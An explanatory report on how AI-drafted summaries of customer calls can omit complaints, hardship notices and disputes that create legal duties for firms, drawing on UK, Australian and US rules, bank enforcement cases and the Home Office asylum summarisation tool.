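# Consequential omissions in AI summaries of customer complaints and hardship signals

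## What is a consequential omission?

A consequential omission occurs when a summary leaves out something in the original record that creates or changes a duty of the firm. Staff at firms that deal with the public, such as banks, lenders, insurers and utilities, used to type a short note after each phone call, chat or letter. Many firms now use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to generate text, to draft these notes. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025), a study from the call-analysis company Observe.AI, reports that contact centres generate millions of such summaries a day.

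An accurate summary can still omit the one thing the customer said that obliged the firm to act, such as a complaint, a mention of illness or debt, or a denial that a charge was theirs. A colleague who later reads the summary without the recording cannot tell that the customer said it.

### How a firm makes the summary

*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that the British bank NatWest uses in one of its business areas to summarise about 12,000 customer conversations a month for more than 300 advisers. The bank records the call or meeting, and an off-the-shelf speech recognition service transcribes it. Every 15 minutes the system collects the waiting transcripts, removes the names of customers and staff (it puts them back afterwards) and splits very long transcripts where the subject changes. It then passes each transcript to an LLM with a prompt, the written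 instructions for what the summary should contain.

NatWest's prompt covers six themes, which advisers chose at a workshop: requests and commitments, questions and answers, financial goals, current investments, attitude to risk, and "soft facts" about the client's wider personal situation. For calls of up to 15 minutes, which make up 82% of the total and have transcripts of about 1,100 words, the prompt allows a summary of 100 to 150 words. The adviser reviews the draft, and the summary and transcript then go into the customer relationship management system, the bank's database of client records.

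A remark can be lost at any of these steps. The speech recogniser may transcribe it wrongly, the prompt may have no theme for it, the summary may omit it to meet the word limit, and a busy adviser may not notice the gap. The NatWest system also produces no summary for calls under three minutes or transcripts under 50 words, because summaries of short calls had been poorer, although customers can complain in under three minutes.

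*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the travel company Airbnb in which one model adds bullet points during the conversation and a second, smaller model discards those it classes as trivial. Firms that buy a summariser often start from the supplier's template. Google Cloud's *Summarization with custom sections* offers six headings: situation, action, resolution, customer satisfaction, reason for cancellation, and entities (names, numbers and the like). AWS, Amazon's cloud computing arm, introduced a summary with three: issue, outcome and action item. Neither set has a heading for a complaint, financial hardship or a disputed charge, although Google's customers can add their own.

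According to AWS's *View generative AI-powered post-contact summaries in Connect Customer*, agents see the finished summary as they close the contact, supervisors can find it in searches, and developers can feed it into other software. AWS presents it as something to read "instead of reading through transcripts and monitoring calls".

### Faithfulness, coverage and omission

The source is the full record behind a summary, such as a recording, transcript, chat log, letter or case file. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the summary. Coverage, which some researchers call recall or completeness, is the share of the source's relevant facts that appear in the summary. If a source contains *N* relevant facts and the summary includes *k* of them, coverage is *k*/*N*. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a version that weights each fact by importance, so omitting a central fact lowers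 the result more than omitting a peripheral one.

A summary can do well on either faithfulness or coverage and badly on the other. A single true sentence about an hour-long call is faithful but covers almost nothing. The gap also appears in working systems. On 1,200 Airbnb support cases, Wu and colleagues report that their best fine-tuned model scored 0.996 for truthfulness and 0.842 for completeness. Both scores came from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess another model's output. Completeness meant that the summary captured the customer's issue and the agent's commitments and solutions. The judge was not asked separately whether the summary included a bereavement or a remark about money.

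A summary is unfaithful when it contains commission errors, which are statements the source does not support, whether the model added or altered them. Researchers often call these hallucinations. A checker can look for such a statement in the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no text to inspect, and that a fully supported summary may still lack a decision, qualification, quantity or condition. Omissions may also be more common. Clinicians who reviewed 147 AI summaries of patient charts flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites this count as a reason for its own work on hospital records.

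Researchers have used different standards for what a summary should include, and therefore for what counts as an omission. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) compared each machine summary with a human-written one and counted anything found only in the human version as an omission. By that measure, at least 70% of the summaries from the pre-trained models of the time had omissions. The method needs a human summary of the same conversation, which a firm no longer has once it has automated its notes. Lin and colleagues avoid this requirement by asking whether a sentence in the record is salient, meaning that a clinician would probably have included it, and then whether the summary covers it. Their model learns salience from clinicians' summaries of past hospital stays.

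Both standards rest on what people have tended to write down, which is a weakness for customer records. If a firm's staff often failed to note complaints, a summariser that dropped the same complaints would pass. The definition of consequential content therefore covers anything in the source that creates or changes a duty of the firm, whether or not staff have usually recorded it. A consequential omission is the absence of such content from the summary.

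### An example call

In this invented example, a woman rings her credit card company to move her payment date. She mentions in passing that this is the third time nobody has rung her back, that since her husband died she cannot cover both this bill and her heating, and that a fee in March was not hers. The agent moves the date, and the summariser produces the following note, Summary A, in which each number marks a separate fact.

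> Customer passed security (1) and asked to move her payment date (2) from the 3rd (3) to the 17th (4), as her pay arrives on the 15th (5). Agent made the change during the call (6). It applies from the June bill (7), and the direct debit will follow the new date (8). Agent will email confirmation (9). Issue resolved.

The call holds twelve facts, and Summary A has the nine routine ones. The other three are consequential:

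- The remark about call-backs is a complaint, an expression of dissatisfaction that the applicable rules require a firm to record and answer. The exact definition varies by regulator.
- The remark about her husband and the heating does two things. It is a vulnerability disclosure, a mention of a circumstance (here bereavement) that makes harm more likely and may call for different treatment. It is also a hardship notice, a borrower's statement that they cannot meet their repayments, which under Australian credit law starts a deadline.
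- The remark about the fee is a dispute, a challenge to a transaction, charge or debt. Some disputes start an investigation that the law requires.

Every sentence in Summary A is true, including "Issue resolved", which is true of the payment date, the only issue in the note. A stricter template would have turned the same omission into a commission error. In Google Cloud's resolution field, "Y" means that all of the customer's issues are resolved and "P" means that only some are, so "Y" would be false for this call.

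### Five cases

Summary A omits the three remarks. A summariser can also lose consequential content while appearing to include it, and it can drop a lot of ordinary content without harm. The entries below are invented variations on the same call.

| Case | Entry in the record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete absence | Summary A as it stands | All three remarks |
| Softening | "Customer gave feedback about call-backs." | Her dissatisfaction, and the fact that this was the third failure |
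| Loss of a detail that matters | "Customer disputes a fee." | The month, which identifies the fee |
| Recorded but not labelled | "Customer said that for the third time nobody had rung her back." The complaint field is empty. | The label that sends the remark to complaints staff |
| Justified condensation | "Customer passed security." | The questions and answers of the security check |

Softening can be hard to distinguish from a commission error. The distortions that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues catalogue in call summaries include reducing strong frustration to mild "dissatisfaction" and merging repeated statements into one, which removes a sign that the customer felt unheard. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a classification of errors in dialogue summaries, would count a changed word as a hallucination if it altered what the speaker meant. Two careful reviewers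 could therefore classify "gave feedback" differently. A workable rule is to ask whether the source supports what the sentence says. The caller did, loosely speaking, give feedback, so the error is an omission. "Customer was happy with call-backs" would be a commission error because the source does not support it.

AI summaries often lose specific details. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had 20 models summarise 2,500 real contact-centre calls, the summaries kept, on average, 54% of the kinds of detail that came up in the call, such as names, dates, sums of money and reference numbers. How much this matters depends on the task. Lin and colleagues label each sentence of a medical record as absent from the summary, directly stated in it, or indirectly covered, which means the summary mentions the matter but leaves out a value, a time or a method. Their detector flags only absent sentences.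 That may be reasonable for a summary of a hospital stay, but in a complaint summary "Customer disputes a fee" would count as indirectly covered, and the disputes team would not know which fee to investigate.

A summary can record a remark without labelling it as a complaint or a sign of hardship, which is not strictly an omission from the text. In a sample summary that Gupta and colleagues print from the NatWest project, one bullet notes a customer's "frustration and disbelief" at a property valuation, and another notes that the client's husband has cancer. The two actions listed at the end are a request for a higher credit limit and a referral of the valuation problem to the mortgage team. The word "complaint" does not appear, and the illness leads to no action. Any measure of coverage would credit the summary with both facts. Where a firm sorts its work by fields and codes, however, a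 remark in free text reaches the complaints team only if someone reads it and recognises it as a complaint. Firms that test for omissions need to count this failure separately, because a better summary will not fix it.

Summaries are meant to condense. A summary can record that a caller passed the security check without repeating her postcode and date of birth. One way to tell condensation from a consequential omission is to have one trained person list the firm's duties from the recording and another list them from the summary alone. If the lists match, the summariser has only condensed.

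### Which omissions matter, and to whom

No summary can keep everything. Under NatWest's limits, the summary of a short call can be at most one-seventh as long as the transcript. The models in the Observe.AI study compressed more, by about 24 to 1 on average, and those that compressed most tended to cover least. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rank information in a clear hierarchy and include the lower levels only as the summary gets longer. A tight limit therefore removes the lowest-ranked information first.

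A test that penalised every missing detail would therefore fail most summaries, even good ones. Ramnath and colleagues applied that standard to summaries of 192 chats between people and AI assistants, and 73.4% lacked some detail. Under a milder standard, which only required a summary to acknowledge each turn of the conversation, 29.7% failed. The researchers call the stricter test unrealistic and describe incompleteness as a grey area, because what a summary needs to include depends on who will use it. Notes written by people also leave things out. When people graded both kinds of note at Airbnb, the agents' own notes scored 0.624 for completeness and the model's scored 0.871.

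*Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Walden and colleagues, 2026) judges a summary by whether it meets its reader's needs. A medical researcher and a family doctor need different information from the same paper on vaccines, and a fluent, accurate, faithful summary can fail either of them. Airbnb chose one reader, the next agent, and told its graders to expect only the key information that agent would need to understand and handle the case.

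For the invented call, the choice of reader would decide whether Summary A's omissions are consequential. An agent answering a later question about the payment date needs only Summary A. A complaints handler needs the missed call-backs, the hardship team needs the bereavement and the heating, and the disputes team needs the fee and its month. None of them can ask for a remark they do not know about, and the firm has the same duties whichever of them opens the file. The omissions can also affect the caller, although she may never see the note. If nobody acts on what she mentioned in passing, she will have to ring again and repeat it all.

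## Which customer remarks create legal duties, and what happens when they are lost?

Whether the caller's three remarks create legal duties for the card company depends on where she lives and which product she holds. Under some rules a spoken remark is enough, while others protect only customers who write, and the deadlines range from days to months. None of the rules described here requires customers to name the right they are using, so the firm has to recognise it from what they say.

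### Complaints and vulnerability in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, defines a complaint in its Handbook as an oral or written expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, whether or not it is justified. The customer must also allege actual or possible financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience, and the matter must fall within the remit of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

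Under the Handbook's dispute resolution rules (DISP), the firm must acknowledge the complaint promptly in writing and investigate it. It has eight weeks to send a final response, or to explain why it cannot yet do so and tell the customer about the ombudsman. For complaints about rights under payment services law, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances. A firm that resolves a complaint by the end of the third business day after receiving it can send a shorter letter, which must still mention the ombudsman. A complaint therefore still counts as one if the agent apologises and fixes the problem during the call. The deadlines run from the day of the call, even if the summary omits the complaint and nobody acts on it.

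From 2027, a lost complaint will also distort the new figures that firms send to the regulator. The FCA's policy statement *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (PS25/19, 2025) replaces five complaints returns with one, which each legal entity will submit every six months. The first reporting period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027, and firms will submit their first returns from 1 July. The FCA will generally publish individual figures only for firms with 500 complaints or more.

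The new return asks for two counts concerning vulnerability:

- complaints from customers whom the firm has identified as being in vulnerable circumstances, whether the customer disclosed this or the firm's systems inferred it;
- complaints about, or caused by, the firm's failure to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability.

If a summary omits a complaint, the complaint may never enter the return. If it keeps the complaint but omits a bereavement mentioned in the same call, the complaint may be missing from the vulnerability counts. Complaints that staff notice can also go unrecorded. During the consultation, several respondents asked the FCA when a firm could properly report no complaints, for example if staff had resolved informal ones without logging them.

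A vulnerability disclosure does not start a fixed deadline. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) separates what firms must do under the Consumer Duty, rules introduced in July 2023, from what they should do under FCA guidance. Firms must provide support that meets the needs of vulnerable customers, avoid disadvantaging them, and monitor the quality of that support. They should make sure frontline staff can recognise vulnerability, help customers disclose their needs, and have systems to note and retrieve that information. If a summary omits a customer's bereavement, the firm has no note of it to retrieve later, even if the agent responded well at the time.

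In the FCA's survey of 725 firms, 88% reported full or strong action to train staff on vulnerability. The regulator also looked more closely at how 29 firms monitored outcomes, and most could not show that they did so effectively for vulnerable customers. The good practice it found included central records that save customers from repeating sensitive information, and AI that helps identify signs of vulnerability.

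### Hardship notices and complaints in Australia

Australian credit law does set a deadline, and a phone call can start it. Section 72 of the National Credit Code applies to borrowers who consider that they are, or will be, unable to meet their obligations under a credit contract. McEvoy (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, reproduces the section in full. It works as follows:

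1. The borrower gives the lender notice, orally or in writing. The section does not prescribe any form of words.
2. Within 21 days the lender may ask for information that bears on whether the borrower can pay, or on how to change the contract. The borrower has 21 days to supply it.
3. The lender must reply in writing. The reply either records an agreed change, or says that there is no agreement, gives the reasons and explains how to complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the country's financial ombudsman.
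4. The reply is due 21 days after the day the lender receives the hardship notice. If the lender asked for information, the reply is due 21 days after the information arrives, or 28 days after the date of the request if the borrower sends nothing.

The lender does not have to agree to a change. It does not have to send the written reply if it and the borrower agree to defer or reduce the borrower's obligations for no more than 90 days. In certain circumstances, it cannot begin enforcement proceedings until 14 days after it has refused in writing.

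Under a provision in force since 13 March 2019, a lender that misses the deadline must still reply, and each further day without a reply is a separate contravention.

The section allows a borrower to give notice orally. In one passage of the judgment, McEvoy writes that case law requires "such a notice" to be in writing, which a reader could take to mean the borrower's notice. Neskovcin (2025) sets out the process more clearly in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank*, explaining that the borrower may speak or write and the lender must reply in writing.

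The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which brought both cases, defines a complaint more broadly than the FCA does. Its definition covers an expression of dissatisfaction where the customer explicitly or implicitly expects a response, and the customer need not allege any loss. Firms usually have 30 calendar days to respond.

### Spoken and written disputes in the US

In the US, the effect of a spoken dispute depends on the product and on who is asking for the money. The table simplifies the main rules.

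| Rule | What it covers | Is a phone call enough? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Errors in electronic transfers, such as debit card payments | Yes, within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. The bank may ask for written confirmation. | The bank must investigate within 10 business days, or usually 45 calendar days if it provisionally credits the account. |
| Regulation Z, billing errors | Errors on credit card statements | No. The creditor must receive a written notice within 60 days after it sends the statement. | The creditor must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and at most 90 days. Meanwhile it may not try to collect the disputed amount. |
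| Regulation Z, unauthorised use | Use of a credit card by someone without authority | Yes | The cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing for unauthorised use after the notice. |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | Debts pursued by a debt collector | No. The consumer must write within 30 days of receiving the collector's notice about the debt. | The collector must stop collecting until it sends verification of the debt. |

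If a customer says on the phone, "That payment was not mine," and means a debit card payment, the bank has to investigate. If she means a credit card purchase, the call limits what she owes for unauthorised use but does not secure the billing-error protections. If she tells a debt collector on the phone that a debt is not hers, the collector does not have to pause collection, but it must mark the debt as disputed if it reports the debt to a credit bureau.

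A summariser therefore needs the customer's words, the product and sometimes the channel to determine what a dispute requires. For example, a chat message counts as written notice of a credit card billing error only if the creditor has said it accepts such notices electronically.

*Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned that a chatbot may fail to recognise when a customer is invoking federal rights. The report covered chatbots, but a system that only summarises customers' remarks could make the same mistake. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 interpretive rules, policy statements and other guidance documents. The chatbot report was research and never bound any firm, and it is unclear how strongly the bureau would press its warning today. The duties it described come from statutes and regulations, such as Regulations E and Z,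 which the withdrawal did not change.

### What unanswered hardship notices cost three Australian banks

Between August 2025 and May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia ordered three of the country's largest banks to pay penalties over unanswered hardship notices. AI summaries caused none of these failures, but the cases show what can happen when a customer tells a bank about hardship and the message does not reach the people who have to answer it.

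*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group* (Beach, 2025) is the case that comes closest to a remark lost from a call. The court ordered the bank to pay A$40 million, including A$15 million for inadequate processes, between September 2019 and September 2023, for recording and responding to certain hardship notices that customers gave to frontline staff. These staff worked in branches and call centres, answered messages in the bank's app, or were outside representatives who arranged loans.

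The other A$25 million concerned the app messages. Between May 2022 and September 2024, ANZ failed to answer at least 488 and possibly as many as 668 hardship notices in time. Each further day without a reply was another contravention, which added at least 185,283 contraventions, or an average of about 380 for each of the 488 notices.

National Australia Bank (NAB) received its customers' notices, but Neskovcin found that specialist hardship staff had then used a software function called "reject hardship request" for purposes it was not designed for. The function removed the account from the hardship workflow, so the bank did not send a reply. This is similar to a summary that records a remark without labelling it, because the bank's system held the information but no longer prompted anyone to act on it.

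NAB and a subsidiary left 345 notices unanswered and had to pay A$15.5 million. One credit card customer gave notice on 19 March 2019 and received a reply on 20 December 2024. The mistake came to light only after ASIC asked the bank for data in 2023. NAB later counted 746 incorrect uses of the function, about 6% of the roughly 12,600 rejected notices it reviewed. The parties agreed that customers had suffered no ascertained loss, but the judge inferred that the silence might have worsened their financial difficulty and distress.

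At **Westpac**, the notices were online forms, and most of the faults lay in the systems that passed them along. McEvoy describes a system called OneClick that should have collected each form and sent it, through other systems, to the team that decides on hardship requests. Some transfers between systems failed. Forms without a valid account number were not passed on, and badly formatted forms would not load. A reconciliation report listed missing applications, but staff did not raise them with the right teams.

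At least 1,013 applications from 1,003 customers did not reach the team or were not processed properly. Westpac gave its written decision on 277 of them late or not at all. It also declined at least 61 requests for lack of information that the customers had supplied.

Between September 2017 and January 2022, Westpac received 16 complaints about unanswered online notices, and staff raised internal reports about missing notices. The bank did not identify the first of the system failures until January 2022, after a customer rang to ask about an application.

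Westpac argued that the number of affected customers was "extremely small" compared with the about 88,975 online notices it had received. The 277 amount to about 3 in every 1,000. McEvoy accepted that the proportion was small but did not think it made the conduct much less serious. The errors were random, so the number was low partly by chance, and the harm to those affected was significant. A summariser that kept 997 of every 1,000 hardship notices would lose about the same proportion.

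Ten of the customers became bankrupt or entered a debt agreement after sending their notices. Westpac recorded adverse repayment information on the credit files of at least 22 affected customers and sold affected customers' accounts to debt purchasers at least 21 times. It paid about A$1.7 million in compensation and refunds, but some of the harm could not be undone. The judge called the bank's conduct grossly negligent, though not deliberate or reckless.

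The A$26 million penalty also covers Westpac's failure to maintain adequate systems and check that they worked, so dividing it by the number of notices would not give the penalty for each one. Justice McEvoy did not set the penalty by multiplying a sum by the number of daily contraventions. ASIC calculated that this method would have allowed a maximum of A$3,299 trillion, which McEvoy said was no meaningful guide.

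#### Why the Westpac figures differ

The count of unanswered notices changed during the case. When ASIC sued in September 2023, it alleged 229, all from a single system failure. The following month, ASIC's *Amended Concise Statement* (2023) widened the claim to seven kinds of failure, moved the end of the period from March 2022 to June 2023 and raised the figure to at least 435. The parties later agreed on 288, then corrected this to 277, which covers more faults and a longer period than the original 229.

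Westpac admitted 223 of the 277. Customers had sent the other 54 before 4 September 2017, more than six years before ASIC sued, and Westpac argued that they were outside the limitation period. McEvoy disagreed because the duty to reply had continued, so the bank was still contravening the law on each day after 13 March 2019 that it did not answer. ASIC's *Federal Court orders Westpac to pay $26 million penalty for hardship failures* mentions "over 200" requests between 2017 and 2023, which fits the 223.

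Under the ruling, a firm that finds old omissions in its summaries may still need to reply to an unanswered Australian hardship notice years later.

### The caller's three remarks under these rules

The table shows how the remarks in the invented call would fare in each country.

| Remark | UK | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rang her back, for the third time | Probably a complaint. It is arguable whether she alleges material inconvenience. | Probably a complaint. It is arguable whether she expects a response. | No general federal deadline for a spoken complaint about service |
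| Since her husband died, she cannot cover both this bill and her heating | Clearly a vulnerability disclosure | A strong case for a hardship notice, but arguable | No equivalent federal right to a reply for credit card customers |
| A fee in March was not hers | A complaint, if she is alleging a financial loss | Probably a complaint | Clearly not enough for billing-error protection, which requires written notice |

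The customer is plainly dissatisfied about the missed call-backs, and under the British definition it doesn't matter that her tone was casual or that she rang about something else. It is less clear whether the inconvenience was "material". One missed call-back might be trivial, but three suggest real inconvenience. In Australia the firm would instead ask whether she expected a response, and she probably did, since she pointed out that nobody had rung her back.

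The FCA's four drivers of vulnerability are health, life events, resilience and capability. The death of the customer's husband is a life event, and her trouble paying for heating suggests low financial resilience, so her lender should take account of her needs and record them. British consumer credit rules also require lenders to show forbearance to customers in or approaching arrears, and her remark gives the lender good reason to ask whether she is.

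It is less certain whether the remark counts as a hardship notice in Australia. The customer said she could not cover both bills, which might mean that she will miss a card payment or that she will pay the card and go without heating. The Westpac judgment is little help, because those customers had filled in a form made for hardship requests. But section 72 depends on what the borrower considers she can pay and requires no set wording. A cautious lender would treat the remark as a hardship notice and count 21 days from the call.

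No written reply is due under the exception for short-term arrangements, which covers changes of up to 90 days. A lender could argue that the exception applied here because the agent's change to her payment date deferred her obligations, but Summary A does not give an end date for the change. She had also asked for the new date because of when her pay arrives, and moving the date does not solve the problem of covering both bills.

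In the UK and Australia, her remark about the March fee could start the ordinary complaints process. In the US, the billing-error rule would apply only if the fee were a kind of error it covers and she wrote within 60 days after the creditor sent the first statement showing the fee.

Her new payment date applies from the June bill, so she may be calling in May. If the statement with the fee went out at the end of March, her deadline to dispute it in writing would fall in late May. A note that she had questioned the fee could prompt a colleague to tell her to write in time. If the summary omits the remark, she may believe she has already disputed the fee and let the deadline pass. The firm would not have broken the billing-error rule, because she never sent the notice that starts its duties. The omission may therefore not be consequential in the US under this report's definition, even though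 she could lose the rule's protection because of it.

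## How does work come to depend on the summary?

When the agent in the invented call closes the contact, Summary A goes into the customer database. Most people who later deal with the caller's account will read the summary but never hear the call. No published study appears to have followed a single summary through a firm, so the table below is a reconstruction. It assumes that the firm uses summaries at every stage, though some firms do not.

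| Stage | How the firm uses Summary A | Effect of the three omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Next agent's briefing | The agent reads it when she next rings. | The agent knows only that she wanted a new payment date. |
| Case routing | Staff or software choose a team from the text and codes. | Nothing goes to the complaints, hardship or disputes team. |
| Complaints register | Staff log the complaints they find in notes. | The register has no entry and no deadline. |
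| Quality check | A reviewer reads a sample of notes. | The call passes, because the note is clear and the agent did what it describes. |
| Reports to managers | Software counts topics across thousands of notes. | The call counts as a resolved request about a payment date. |
| Ombudsman file | The firm sends its records after she complains that it ignored her. | The file suggests that she never raised the matter. |

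By the last stage the firm has several records that agree with one another because they all derive from one note. An investigator could mistake this agreement for corroboration. The recording would settle the question if the firm still had it and someone listened to it.

### Where the saved time comes from

Besides the summariser for advisers described earlier, NatWest uses AI summaries in its much larger retail bank. In a review of its work in 2025, NatWest Group reports that AI tools there saved more than 70,000 hours "through automated call summaries and simplified complaint responses". It does not say how much of that time the summaries saved. If they saved all 70,000 hours, at two minutes per call, they would have covered 2.1 million calls.

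The bank also reports that summarisation tools give relationship managers in private banking and wealth management 30% more time for customer conversations. In July 2026 NatWest Group added that 1,200 staff who serve mid-sized businesses had saved 22,000 hours through AI-enabled meeting preparation, or about 18 hours each. These figures show how much work now involves the tools, but neither statement gives an error rate, so they don't show how often the tools omit something. The bank also looks forward to a "complete customer memory", but doesn't explain what it would contain.

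Computer Weekly's *NatWest hails progress after £1.2bn spent on tech last year* credits the 70,000 hours to call summaries alone, but the figure in the bank's own post also covers complaint responses. A reader who saw only the article would have no reason to suspect this.

AI summaries save time at two points. First, the agent checks a draft instead of writing the note. This is quicker, but writing the note made the agent think back over the call while it was fresh, and checking a draft directs attention to what the draft contains. Later, colleagues save time by reading the summary instead of going back to the transcript or recording.

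A colleague can sometimes spot a false statement in a summary without opening the source, because it conflicts with something else in the file. An omission creates no such conflict, so the colleague can notice it only by opening the source or hearing the remark again from the customer. Staff who save time by not opening the source therefore lose a chance to find the omission.

### How many remarks survive

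Some invented percentages show how losses add up. Suppose customers make 1,000 consequential remarks. Transcription keeps 98% of them, the summariser keeps 92% of those, and the reader acts on 95% of what the summary contains:

0.98 × 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

About 857 remarks, or 86%, lead to action. Transcription loses 20, the summariser 78 and the reader 45.

The multiplication is exact only if the stages are independent, meaning that a remark that was hard to transcribe is no more likely than any other to be lost later. In practice, a mumbled aside may be at risk at every stage. As many as 92% of remarks could survive if the same ones are vulnerable throughout, and 85% survive if the losses never overlap, so the overall figure does not change much either way.

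Independence matters far more when a firm relies on later checks to find what the first reader missed. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of lost remarks. If they worked independently from the recordings, fewer than one of the 143 lost remarks would get past all three. If they read only the summaries, they could recover the 45 remarks that the first reader overlooked there, but adding reviewers would not recover the 98 that the summaries left out.

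A single reviewer who compared the summaries with the recordings and caught half of the omissions would recover about 49 of those 98. Half may be optimistic, judging by earlier medical results collected in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI clinical notes. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which the paper treats as an upper bound. In another, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions that researchers had planted. Staff who review customer calls may do better or worse.

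### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The nearest documented public case is at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool briefly summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, for the officials who decide the claims. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by Open Rights Group in October 2026, the tool uses GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Open Rights Group is a digital rights organisation that wants the tool suspended.

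The Home Office tested the tool between May and October 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. That implies about 49 minutes per transcript instead of 72. The officials logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.

Specialists checked every pilot summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation does not break these down by fault. It found that decisions were of similar quality in both groups, and no reviewer cited the tool as a reason a decision failed the quality review. These results are reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but they cannot show how officials would have decided with the other 9%, which they never received.

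All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026, without that check on every summary. Specialists instead checked a sample of 203 summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that failed or raised a concern went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

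The definition of "failed" comes from the ministry's reply to a freedom of information request, which Illingworth quotes. A summary failed if the specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a poor relevance score.

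| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before use | 203, against an estimated 70,000 cases |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or low consistency |
| Failed | 9% | 22% |
| Failures due to omission | Not published | Not published |

The number of omissions among the 45 failures is therefore unknown. Some summaries may have failed because an omission made them useless for orientation. Others may have left out a crucial fact and still been among the 139 that passed, so the 22% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for omissions.

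EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by an immigration law network, quotes campaigners who compare the pilot's 9% failure rate with 22% at the first review and 15% at the second. This comparison doesn't show that the tool got worse after the pilot, because the pilot and the later reviews failed summaries on different grounds. It is also unclear how the specialists chose the 203, about 0.3% of the estimated cases.

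It is disputed whether officials still read the transcripts. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, 2026). Quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Open Rights Group objects in its June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, that nobody requires officials to check the AI's output against the source. Both statements can be true, since an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary.

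Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that officials read it instead of the transcript. This is probably too strong, because officials told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory and oriented them, and people can read a document faster when they know what it is about. But the evaluation did not measure how much of each transcript officials read, so it cannot rule out that they skipped parts.

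Officials get little help checking a point in a summary. The designers of the pilot tool left out references to the transcript to keep it simple, and some officials said they saved hardly any time as a result. Staff can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Asylum seekers, who would know best what is missing, can correct the interview record but do not see the summary. Bank customers usually do not see the notes of their calls either.

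None of these documents identifies an asylum claim that an official decided wrongly because of a summary. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports the ministry's position that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation. The borders inspectorate has asked the campaigners for more information as it plans next year's inspections.

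A second public body, the Disclosure and Barring Service, has since begun to work in a similar way. The Service decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. AI summaries are attached to about 1,200 of its referrals a month, according to Illingworth (2026) in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The Service has published no accuracy figure for them.

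### Do readers go back to the source?

Experiments in other settings suggest that summaries change what readers think, though seeing the source can reverse the change. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to judge four products from Amazon. Participants saw each product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to contradict the reviews.

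Whatever people read first anchored their judgement. The reviews could still shift people's opinion after they had read the summary, but the summary had much less influence on those who had started with the reviews. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. This is a reason for caution about the Home Office interviews, in which no official felt that the summary had influenced a decision.

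The result is encouraging for a firm whose staff open the transcript. But the experiment showed the reviews to everyone, whereas a busy agent has to decide to open the transcript. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click on the links. They also cite a study of social media threads in which AI summaries led readers to think polarised discussions were balanced, an effect similar to softening a complaint into "feedback".

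A larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), showed 2,004 people mock search pages on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its stance, compared with people who saw none. As in the Amazon study, the summaries differed in what they asserted. Neither experiment tested a summary that was accurate but omitted the decisive point, as Summary A does. A colleague reading Summary A may be less likely to open the source than someone whose summary looks odd.

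AI help can also make people more accurate, and people can check its answers without rereading everything. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on skin conditions, with some of the AI's answers or citations deliberately wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw only the passages a search tool had retrieved did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right were also fast, but they trusted it too much and made more mistakes.

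Retrieved passages would not reveal the omissions in Summary A, which has no statement about the March fee from which to start a search.

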